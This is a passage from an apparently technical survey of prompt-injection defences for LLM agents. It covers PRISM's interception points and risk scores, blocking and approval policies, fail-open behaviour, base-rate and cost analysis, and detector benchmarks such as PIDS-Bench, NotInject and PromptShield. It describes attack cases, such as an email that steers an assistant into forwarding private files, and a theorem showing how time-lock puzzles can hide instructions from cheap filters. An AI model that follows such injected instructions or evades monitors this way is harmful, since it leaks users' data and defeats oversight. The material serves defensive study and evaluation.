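PRISM combines text detectors with policy checks and requires no changes to OpenClaw's own code. Inside the OpenClaw gateway, a plug-in intercepts events at ten points, which Li groups into five phases. Optional separate programs scan text, enforce tool permissions, watch important files and give operators a dashboard.

| Phase | Interception points | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
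| Arrival | A message arrives; the gateway builds the prompt | Scans the request for a summary; adds a warning to the prompt if risk has built up |
| Before execution | The model requests a tool call | Checks the file search and the attempt to send email |
| After execution | The tool returns a result; the gateway stores it | Scans the stranger's message; removes suspicious text before storage |
| Outbound | The gateway writes a message; the gateway sends it | Looks for leftover instructions in the reply, then for credentials and high risk |
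| Maintenance | A sub-agent starts; a session ends; the gateway starts | Refuses new sub-agents at high risk; clears the session's score; restores saved scores |

PRISM does not flag the user's request for a summary. The stranger's message arrives as a tool result, so PRISM first scans it after the mail tool has run. If the message looks suspicious, PRISM can raise the session's risk score. To forward the private files, the model has to make another tool call, which PRISM can block if the destination or file path breaks a rule, or if the session's score is too high for risky tools.

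The score lets several weak signals add up. Suppose PRISM warns the model at 40 points, blocks risky tools at 80 and refuses to start sub-agents (helper agents that take over part of a task) at 120. One suspicious message worth 50 points triggers only the warning. A second worth 35 brings the total to 85, so PRISM blocks risky tools such as sending email. Each signal's points expire after a set time. If the first message's points had expired before the second arrived, the total would be 35 and PRISM would do nothing. A short expiry time therefore makes slow attacks harder to detect, while a long one keeps a session restricted after a false alarm. PRISM keeps separate scores for conversations and sessions so that one user's suspicious message doesn't restrict another user who shares the same channel.

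Li tested PRISM on 110 hand-written cases, including 60 attacks. Thirty of the cases were short texts. The rules alone classified 15 of these correctly, and adding the judge's prepared verdicts raised that to 26. The four remaining errors were harmless texts with rule scores so high that PRISM labelled them malicious without consulting the judge. PRISM made no mistakes on 33 policy cases, made up of 18 forbidden tool calls and 15 permitted ones.

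Li also ran 80 of the cases with a real model, Qwen3 8B, as judge. The complete system stopped 42 of 44 attacks. Without the program that enforces tool permissions, it stopped 24, and the 18 additional misses were exactly the forbidden tool calls. The complete system also flagged 5 of 36 harmless cases (14%). None of those 5 were among the 15 tool calls that the policy expressly permitted, so the false positive rate on the other 21 harmless cases was 24%.

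Li presents this pilot evidence as preliminary. Li wrote both the defence and the test cases. A perfect result on the policy cases shows that the software applies the rules it was given, but not that an operator would write the right rules for a real office. The sample is also small. Even if the 33 cases were a random sample of real tool calls, a true error rate as high as 9% could plausibly produce no errors. The test software ran PRISM's components without a complete gateway handling real users, so the results are weak evidence of how PRISM would perform in service.

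### From recording to ending the session

Once a check has flagged the attempt to forward the files, the defence has six main responses.

| Response | What happens to the email | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | It leaves, and the log notes the suspicion | Time to review the entry |
| Warn the model | It leaves if the model ignores the warning | Possibly an overcautious answer |
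| Redact | It leaves without the flagged material | Missing text, which the recipient may not notice |
| Ask a person | It waits for a decision | An interruption |
| Deny | It doesn't leave, but the assistant keeps working | A failed step, perhaps a failed task |
| End the session | It doesn't leave, and all work stops | The whole task |

The right choice depends on what a missed attack and a false alarm would each cost, and on how rare attacks are.

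FIDES denies only the blocked call and informs the planning model, which can look for another way to finish the task. Microsoft says a Copilot Studio agent stops at once and notifies the user when the outside monitor blocks a call. Letting the agent continue preserves more useful work, but leaves a possibly manipulated model running with its other tools.

The connection between a detector and an agent can rule out some responses. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" from an outside monitor. According to the security vendor Pangea, if an operator sets a rule in its detector to redact or otherwise alter data, in this setup the rule only logs the problem and the tool call goes ahead.

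Asking a person for approval works best when the software can hold the action until they answer. Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, tracks data labels through the commands an agent runs. It keeps a command's file changes in a temporary layer, and if any change breaks a policy, the user approves or rejects them all together. A network request can't be undone once sent, so Flowsh blocks it until the agent gets approval to retry.

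Users tire of permission requests. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of them and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Some products now let a model decide instead, as Claude Code does in its auto mode. PRUDENTIA, an agent from Kolluri and colleagues, can instead ask the user whether to trust an email. If the email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a sensitive tool call, the user answers one question instead of ten. A wrong answer can do more harm, though, because trusting a malicious email could let the agent follow every instruction in it.

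### Detect-only mode

Like Prompt Shields, Google's screening service Model Armor has a detect-only mode, called "inspect only". According to Google Cloud's documentation, the other mode, "inspect and block", is the default.

Starting a new rule in detect-only mode is useful because nobody knows in advance how it will behave on an application's own traffic. If an assistant makes 10,000 tool calls a day and the rule flags 1% of them, blocking immediately would interrupt 100 calls a day, most of them probably legitimate. A week of records shows which users and tools the rule affects, so the operator can correct it before it stops anyone's work. The operator can measure the rule's precision by reviewing the flagged calls. To measure recall, the operator also has to plant test attacks or examine a sample of the unflagged calls, because the flagged calls don't include missed attacks.

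During a record-only trial, the defence doesn't stop any attacks. The trial can also become permanent, with nobody reading the records. An operator can reduce the risk by blocking irreversible actions, such as sending files outside the organisation, from the start and only recording the rest.

### When the check itself breaks

If a check crashes or takes too long, a system that fails open lets the action through, while one that fails closed stops it. One description of Copilot Studio's external monitoring says that Microsoft gives the monitor one second to reply, after which the agent assumes approval. Pangea's documentation gives the same limit, but says that Copilot Studio then applies the error behaviour the operator has configured. The limit rules out some detectors. In Li's test with a real judge, the complete PRISM system took more than 15 seconds in one case in twenty.

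Failing open keeps the application running. If agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and the check times out on 0.1% of them, failing closed would stop 100 calls a day, nearly all of them harmless if attacks are rare. It would also stop every agent if the monitor went down completely. But failing open removes the protection whenever the check is overloaded, and an attacker may be able to overload it. CapSeal fails closed, refusing a request that doesn't match the approved structure before it touches the key. This suits a component that protects credentials, because an hour's delay usually does less harm than a stolen key.

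If PRISM's scanner fails, PRISM adds a limited amount to the session's risk score and carries on, so one failure blocks nothing by itself, but repeated failures can. In Li's tests with the scanner unavailable, the added risk led PRISM to block some harmless texts that quoted attacks. PRISM also keeps enforcing its rules when it can't write to its chained audit log, which may leave a gap in the record.

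An operator can make this choice separately for each tool. The email assistant could fail open when it searches the calendar and fail closed when it sends an attachment to a new address.

### Lost work and misuse of permitted actions

Policy checks stop useful work as well as attacks. With Flowsh and no one to approve exceptions, GPT-6.2 Sol completed 58.8% of runs on the office-style tasks, compared with 94.1% under the loose setting. With Flowsh, the model completed all 24 runs where the data were all trusted, or untrusted but public, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. An email assistant handles both kinds of data, since a mailbox holds strangers' messages alongside private ones.

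Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons leave out the main benefit, which is fewer human approvals. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, so they argue that a fair comparison should count approvals. They define the human load as the total number of approvals in the tasks an agent completes, and TCR@*k* as the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average for the whole set of tasks. When it used labels and asked only about actions that broke a policy, it needed 32.4 and completed just as many tasks. FIDES needed 18.8. With no approvals (TCR@0), the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model the policies, completed 59.1%.

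Kim and colleagues found a larger reduction in approvals with a current model. When a person could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office-style runs with 1.2 approvals per completed task. The loose setting, which asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, completed 96.1% but needed 6.7 approvals per completed task. Each command-line call took 0.4 to 1 second with Flowsh, instead of less than 0.1. Both teams assumed that the person always approves and rejects correctly. Real people should make fewer mistakes when they are asked less often, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the extra information Flowsh can show helps people make better decisions.

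The reply about approvals doesn't apply to attacks that use only permitted actions. FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA all treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted, so their guarantees don't cover direct injection, jailbreaks or poisoned tool descriptions. Their rules also don't prevent the model's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong colleague from a list of permitted recipients. Even an attack from untrusted content can do some harm without breaking a rule. For example, a malicious email might cause the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary, which the assistant then delivers to the right person.

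Defences usually combine fixed rules with detectors. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends giving agents only the privileges they need, for as short a time as possible, and asking the user to confirm risky actions as a last line of defence. It lists extra complexity, delay and false positives among the drawbacks. Fixed rules on tool calls offer little help against the misleading summary, so the user depends on a detector that screens the stranger's message before any model reads it, or on noticing that something is missing.

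## Theory: rare attacks, the cost of errors and the limits of filters

When attacks are rare, almost all the messages a detector screens are harmless, so most of its alarms can be false even if it makes few mistakes. Whether it should block flagged messages anyway depends on how much harm comes from blocking a harmless message and how much from missing an attack. That decision also requires an estimate of how common attacks are, which can't be derived from theory.

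### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an LLM application handles 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector flags 95 of the attacks, a recall of 95%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so its precision is 0.9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms and raises precision to 16%. Half the alarms would be real if the detector flagged about one harmless request in 10,500.

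If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

Better recall barely helps here. A detector that caught every attack but kept the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.99% instead of 0.94%. Precision stays low because an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only *R*/*F*, which is 95 in this example. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the check, so they are still only about 1 to 105 after an alarm.

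The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through its consequences for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a small network produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. A detector that catches both intrusions but wrongly flags one event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so its precision is about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do, and that the false positive rate in this example has to be below 1 in 100,000.

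The worry was that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. The attack rate was also an assumption, as it is in the example of 100 attacks in a million requests, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact figure. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that the precision of one trained classifier would fall from 89% when one text in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

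The rarity of attacks also makes a detector's negative results look more informative than they are. In the example, 99.9995% of the requests that the detector doesn't flag are harmless, but so are 99.99% of all requests.

A cascade improves precision because attacks are much more common among the requests that reach the second check than in the overall traffic. If a second detector had the same detection and false-positive rates as the first (95% and 1%) and made its errors independently, it would flag about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests, for a precision of 47%. Real detectors probably do worse, since both may well misclassify the same harmless text, such as a newsletter that quotes an attack.

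### False alarms over an agent's steps

An agent may read 20 tool results during one task. If a detector checks each result with a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks. The same calculation applies to a long document split into 20 segments. In general, *n* checks with a false positive rate of *F* interrupt a share 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ of harmless tasks, which is 63% for 100 checks at a 1% rate. To interrupt no more than 1% of harmless 20-step tasks, the detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

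In practice, errors aren't fully independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one tool's output format may do so several times in the same task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how many tasks such errors would stop in AgentDojo, where the tasks averaged between three and four tool outputs each. A detector that flagged 3.5% of harmless outputs would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks, and one that flagged 29.5% would have stopped 59.8%. With independent errors and tasks of equal length, the figures would have been about 12% and 71%. The formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, but can overstate how many tasks a detector would stop if it often flags harmless outputs.

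Repetition helps attackers in the same way. If a detector has 95% recall and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded messages has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, though the model may still ignore that message.

### When blocking is worth it

Low precision doesn't by itself make blocking a mistake. Suppose that a wrongful block costs *B*, a missed attack costs *L*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of an attack is *p*, allowing the action costs *pL* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when

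*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so an operator should block even an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Applied to the million daily requests, the rule gives these total costs, in units of one wrongful block:

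| Policy | Daily cost if *L* = 50 | Daily cost if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Block on every alarm, false positive rate 1% | about 10,250 | about 15,000 |
| Block on every alarm, false positive rate 0.05% | about 750 | about 5,500 |

The detector with 0.9% precision is well worth using if a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does only 50 times as much, precision must exceed about 2% for blocking to be worthwhile, so blocking on that detector's alarms does more harm than having no detector.

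Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) argue in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that a detector's best setting depends on the costs of errors and on how common attacks are, so they object to judging detectors by a fixed ceiling on false alarms, as Axelsson did. Their example uses traffic from a 1998 test on a simulated air force network, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and assumes that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At the setting with the lowest expected cost, one detector caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions. About three in four of its alarms would be false, but responding to them would still reduce the expected cost per session from 0.033 to 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm. If intrusions were rarer than about one in 15 million sessions, ignoring the alarms would cost less. If they made up more than 0.7% of sessions,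 treating every session as an intrusion would cost less.

*B* and *L* are hard to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share their costs, and recommend that each organisation work out its own from the steps it would take after each kind of error. The cost of a wrongful block may also rise as such blocks accumulate. According to *Parallax* (2026), wrongful blocks erode users' trust and give them a reason to switch the protection off, as happened with antivirus software that blocked too much.

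*L* differs between actions, so a single threshold for a whole application is rarely right. With *B* = 1, an operator should block an action that could create a wrong calendar entry (*L* = 10) when the probability of attack is above 9%, and one that could leak a client file (*L* = 1,000) when it is above 0.1%.

### A third option: allow the action and review the log

The cost rule extends to the record-only response, in which a doubtful action goes ahead and someone reviews the log entry afterwards. The classical source for a third option is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which a classifier abstains when it is too uncertain. Log review differs from abstention in that the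 action has already happened when someone reviews it.

Let *r* be the cost of a review and *d* the share of the loss that a review comes too late to repair. The table uses *B* = 1, *L* = 1,000, *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2.

| Choice | Expected cost | At *p* = 0.0003 | At *p* = 0.001 | At *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | *pL* | **0.30** | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Allow and review | *r* + *dpL* | 0.56 | **0.70** | 2.50 |
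| Block | (1 − *p*)*B* | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.99** |

Reviewing becomes cheaper than allowing when *p* exceeds *r* / ((1 − *d*)*L*), which is about 0.0006. Blocking becomes cheaper than reviewing when *p* exceeds (*B* − *r*) / (*B* + *dL*), which is about 0.0025. Reviewing is the cheapest of the three options between those two probabilities.

This middle range exists only if *r* < (1 − *d*) × *BL* / (*B* + *L*). When a missed attack costs far more than a wrongful block, the right-hand side is close to (1 − *d*)*B*. A review must then cost less than about 0.8*B* if a fifth of the loss is irreversible, and less than about 0.1*B* if nine tenths is irreversible. If the whole loss is irreversible (*d* = 1), reviewing is never worthwhile under this formula, because it adds a cost and recovers nothing. The log may still help prevent the next attack, but the formula does not include that benefit.

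Sending private files to a stranger is close to that extreme because the disclosure can't be undone. A changed calendar entry is close to the other because the user can change it back. Detect-only mode with a diligent reviewer is therefore a sensible policy for calendar changes but a poor one for outgoing attachments. The operator has to decide beforehand whether to allow irreversible actions, block them or ask a person.

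The same formula applies to asking the user first. If an interruption costs *q* and the user wrongly approves a share *m* of attacks, the expected cost is *q* + *mpL*. A distracted user therefore raises the expected cost just as an irreversible action does, and asking is pointless if the user approves everything. The formula assumes a fixed cost per review, but a reviewer with 10,000 entries a day will probably read each less carefully than one with ten.

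### From a score to a probability

These thresholds apply to probabilities, and a detector's score is often a poor estimate of one. Suppose its developers trained it on texts of which half were attacks, and that its scores are accurate probabilities for such a mixture. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting the scores to traffic in which attacks are rarer. In odds, the adjustment multiplies the old odds by the ratio of attacks to harmless texts in the new traffic, because in training that ratio was 1. With one attack per 10,000 requests:

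- A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become 99 to 9,999, or a probability of just under 1%.
- A score of 0.95 becomes 0.19%.
- A score of 0.80 becomes 0.04%.

Given the costs in the table, the operator should block the first request, review the second and allow the third. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the operator would have treated all three as attacks.

Elkan's formula assumes that attacks and harmless texts differ from those in training only in their proportions. New kinds of attack break that assumption. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies the resulting failure, in which a detector gives a real attack a low score and other software treats that score as strong evidence of safety. The three-way rule would let such an attack through without review, even if the operator had chosen the costs carefully.

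### Prompts that no cheap filter can recognise

More training data can correct some of these errors, but for certain models no amount of training would produce a reliable prompt filter that needs much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this under a cryptographic assumption in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. In their setting, a filter reads each prompt before an untrusted model does and must accept nearly all harmless prompts. The filter's developers can try out prompts on the model but can't see the model's internal workings.

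The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The maker knows the two primes whose product is *n*, which allows a shortcut. For example, suppose *n* = 77 and the task is to square 2 ten times. A solver goes through all ten steps to reach 16. A maker who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the solver has to do vastly more work than the maker.

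Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can hide an instruction encrypted with such a puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. In their setup, the LLM has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the instruction, but a much faster filter does not. Until the puzzle is solved, the prompt is practically indistinguishable from a harmless one, so the filter flags both kinds at almost the same rate. *R*/*F* is then close to 1, which means that a flagged prompt is hardly more likely to be an attack than any other prompt.

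The theorem assumes that nobody can do the squarings quickly without knowing the primes, which decades of experience support but no one has proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts vary enough to leave room for the hidden puzzle, and that the filter is much faster than the model, by more than a small constant factor. If the model takes about *t* steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly *t* to the power ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover a judge that needs as much computation as the protected model. Ball and colleagues question the point of such a judge, since its owner could use it in place of the untrusted model and would still have to make sure it was safe. That objection is weaker for an email assistant, whose operator trusts both models and fears only that a stranger will manipulate one of them. A judge without tools can't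 forward files even if the stranger fools it.

The model is the least realistic part of the theorem. The proof shows that a model with this weakness can exist by constructing one that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The example is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary models decode puzzles. The stranger's email has to contain instructions that the assistant's model will understand and follow, and a filter can often recognise those too. The theorem gives no recall or false positive rate for any existing detector, so how often filters succeed has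 to be measured.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Activation probes use those internals, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they work.

Another theorem shows that, for some definitions of harm, no efficient filter that reads the model's answers can separate harmful ones from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan whose wording subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. They also point out that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to determine. Checking an email's recipient against the user's contacts is one such easy case.

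## Detector tests: attacks caught and harmless text blocked

A detector's results on a fixed set of labelled texts depend heavily on which texts researchers choose. In *PIDS-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark by Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, one detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in one set and 31.4% in another.

### One score for two kinds of error

Many papers combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, which is their harmonic mean:

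F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both close to 1. The detector in the earlier example of 1,000 messages, with 90% recall, a 2% false positive rate and 31% precision, has an F1 of 0.46. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, the same detector would flag 900 attacks and about 20 harmless messages, for an F1 of 0.94.

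Test sets are often balanced this way. In PIDS-Bench's ordinary test set, 53% of the texts are attacks. A high F1 on such a set is a poor predictor of how many alarms will be false in service, where attacks are rare.

### Harmless prompts about security

Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves: a simple statistical model that weighs words and word pairs, and two small neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The other four were ready-made. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI look specifically for injections, while Shire and Kim class Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as general safety models. The main comparison kept every detector at a fixed setting, normally a threshold of 0.5, on several separate sets:

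- **Ordinary texts:** 3,918 attacks and harmless prompts, similar to the training data.
- **Hard but harmless prompts:** 1,472 prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and had the other 600 written for the test.
- **Disguised attacks:** 405 attacks with altered characters.
- **Other domains:** 2,000 texts about medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks.
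- **Other formats:** 1,998 texts in unusual layouts, such as the format a tool might return.

A typical hard prompt is a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Shire and Kim selected the public prompts by topic, whether or not any detector flagged them.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary texts | Public hard prompts flagged | Written hard prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
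| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-based model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The first three detectors had an advantage on the ordinary texts because they had trained on similar ones, but even the best of them flagged nearly a third of the public hard prompts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged far fewer but missed 63% of the ordinary attacks. Wrong labels can't explain false positive rates this high. A second person rechecked 200 of the hard prompts without seeing the first labels or any detector's output, and agreed with the first labels on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

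Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for the three detectors they had trained, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public hard prompts. This was still true after they trained each neural network five times from different random starting points. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-based model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Many of the false positives had high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of the hard prompts a score of 0.9 or more.

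Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts containing security language to the training data. DeBERTa-v3's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written hard prompts, but barely changed on the public ones, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the second change varied too much between training runs to be conclusive. The added prompts resembled the written set, so the networks had probably learned to recognise that style of prompt. Testing on the written prompts alone would have hidden the remaining false positives. Shire and Kim didn't test extra training on prompts from the public collections, which might work better.

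DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the harmless public prompts phrased like instructions, such as requests to play a role, but only 25% of the others. Its false positive rates on the three public collections were 37.0%, 18.3% and 4.7%. The overall rate was 31% because the collection with the highest rate supplied about three quarters of the prompts. Weighting the collections equally would give an average of 20%.

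Shire and Kim warn that these are stress sets, designed to expose errors, and that their false positive rates are not estimates for live traffic. The live rate depends on how often people discuss security, so a detector would flag more harmless text in a security company's email assistant than in a florist's. If a tenth of an application's harmless texts resembled the public hard prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, DeBERTa-v3 would flag about 4% of them (0.1 × 31.4% + 0.9 × 1.2%).

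### Unfamiliar subjects, formats and attacks

A change of subject can make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless text. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks written in the vocabulary of programming and flagged 2.9% of harmless code. On legal texts it caught 99% of attacks but flagged about 25% of harmless passages, although that rate varied widely between training runs. Neither problem is visible in its F1 of 0.889 across all four subjects.

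Formatting matters too, especially for a detector that reads tool results. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72% of harmless prompts when Shire and Kim wrapped them in a data format that tools commonly return. These prompts were already hard, so the rate for ordinary tool results should be lower. Long texts are also difficult for some detectors. Zou and colleagues found that three research detectors, DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker, had extremely high false positive rates on harmless sets with long texts.

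Detectors of harmful content also perform worse on unfamiliar material. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on users' prompts, models' final answers and the reasoning models write before answering. WildGuard, for example, had an F1 of 0.86 on the prompts but 0.60 on the reasoning.

Detection scores can also be inflated when the test attacks resemble the training attacks. DeBERTa-v3 caught 98.7% of PIDS-Bench's disguised attacks, but the same kinds of disguise had appeared in its training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a pattern-based detector on three benchmarks that had played no part in its design, and the detector caught at most about 35–45% of subtle indirect injections. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) extended two existing benchmarks with new types of attack and prompts containing several tasks. Defences that had worked well on the original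 benchmarks showed clear weaknesses on the extended one. Wang, Zhang and Gu were also promoting their own detector, which did better.

### NotInject: harmless prompts with suspicious words

Some false positives occur because detectors learn to react to single words. "Ignore" appears in many injections, but also in a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject test to measure this effect. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless texts, then removed irrelevant ones with help from a language model and three human reviewers. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words, and people checked them.

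In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open-source injection detectors on a set of harmless prompts. Each detector wrongly flagged more than 40% of them.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight more recent guard models. These results are for three of them:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% (2 of 113) | 5.3% (6) | 10.6% (12) |
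| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% (1) | 3.5% (4) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaDA-Guard, the team's own model, estimates how likely a text's words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe, then chooses the label that fits better. Lek and colleagues used this method instead of predicting a label directly from the text so that a single word would have less influence on the verdict.

These figures are much better than those from 2024, but the two groups of models do different jobs. The 2026 models screen for harmful content, so a clean result on NotInject doesn't show that they can catch injections. Software that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score. Google's ShieldGemma had no false positives either, but two of its three versions had an average F1 of only about 0.35 on harmful-content tests, so it may just flag very little.

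Li and Liu also trained a detector, InjecGuard, to avoid the problem. They ran each word or word fragment in its vocabulary through an early version separately, then added 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged ones to the training data. The improved detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject. However, the same language model wrote the added sentences and the NotInject prompts, and the PIDS-Bench results suggest that some of the improvement may not carry over to prompts from other sources.

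### Recall at a low false positive rate

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that, because attacks are rare, a useful detector needs an extremely low false positive rate, and that tests should measure recall at that rate. They set each detector's threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate, from 1% down to 0.05%, and counted the attacks it caught. Their test used about 24,000 texts.

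The table also gives AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
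| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Even the largest PromptShield detector, with a nearly perfect AUC, missed more than half the attacks at a 0.05% false positive rate. That detector is about as large as some of the models that detectors protect, so it takes more compute to run than the small classifiers.

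In Meta's own tests, Prompt Guard had a recall of 71% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 12.8% in the tests by Jacob and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from what counted as an attack. Jacob and colleagues tested only for indirect injection and treated every ordinary chatbot request as harmless because they considered users unlikely to attack themselves. They ignored Prompt Guard's separate jailbreak classifications. An operator who also wants to stop jailbreaks would need a different test.

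PromptShield's detectors probably benefited from training on the same general types of attack as those in the test, although the training and test texts came from different datasets. Jacob and colleagues also used the test texts to choose the thresholds, which an operator can't do with future traffic. They write that they should have used separate data, and recommend that others do so.

### Small decision models and unfinished answers

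A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It can act as a judge with an adjustable threshold. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven decision models and two general-purpose models on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. The attacks came from Tensor Trust, an online game where players try to extract a secret or take control of a model. Half of the harmless queries contained suspicious terms such as "password".

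| Model | Recall at threshold 0.5 | Harmless queries flagged | Recall at 1% false positives | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 11% | 1 of 150 | 23% | 0.04 s |
| Laya-421M | 61% | 2 | 61% | 0.06 s |
| d1-3B | 57% | 0 | 81% | 0.02 s |
| Tev1-4B | 73% | 0 | 96% | 0.13 s |
| Nimble-9B | 73% | 0 | 79% | 0.34 s |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 82% | 0 | 99% | 0.06 s |
| Clef-27B | 96% | 0 | 99% | 0.82 s |
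| Qwen3.5-4B, one-token answer | 52% | 0 | 95% | 0.11 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 55% | 0 | 55% | 28.6 s |

The decision model Tev1-4B and the one-token version of Qwen3.5-4B share an underlying model. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Tev1-4B caught many more attacks, but the difference almost disappeared when Delaunay adjusted the thresholds. Tev1-4B's main advantage is therefore that its scores need less adjustment. The recall figures at a 1% false-positive rate are unreliable because 1% of 150 harmless queries is only one or two queries, so a different borderline example could move the threshold.

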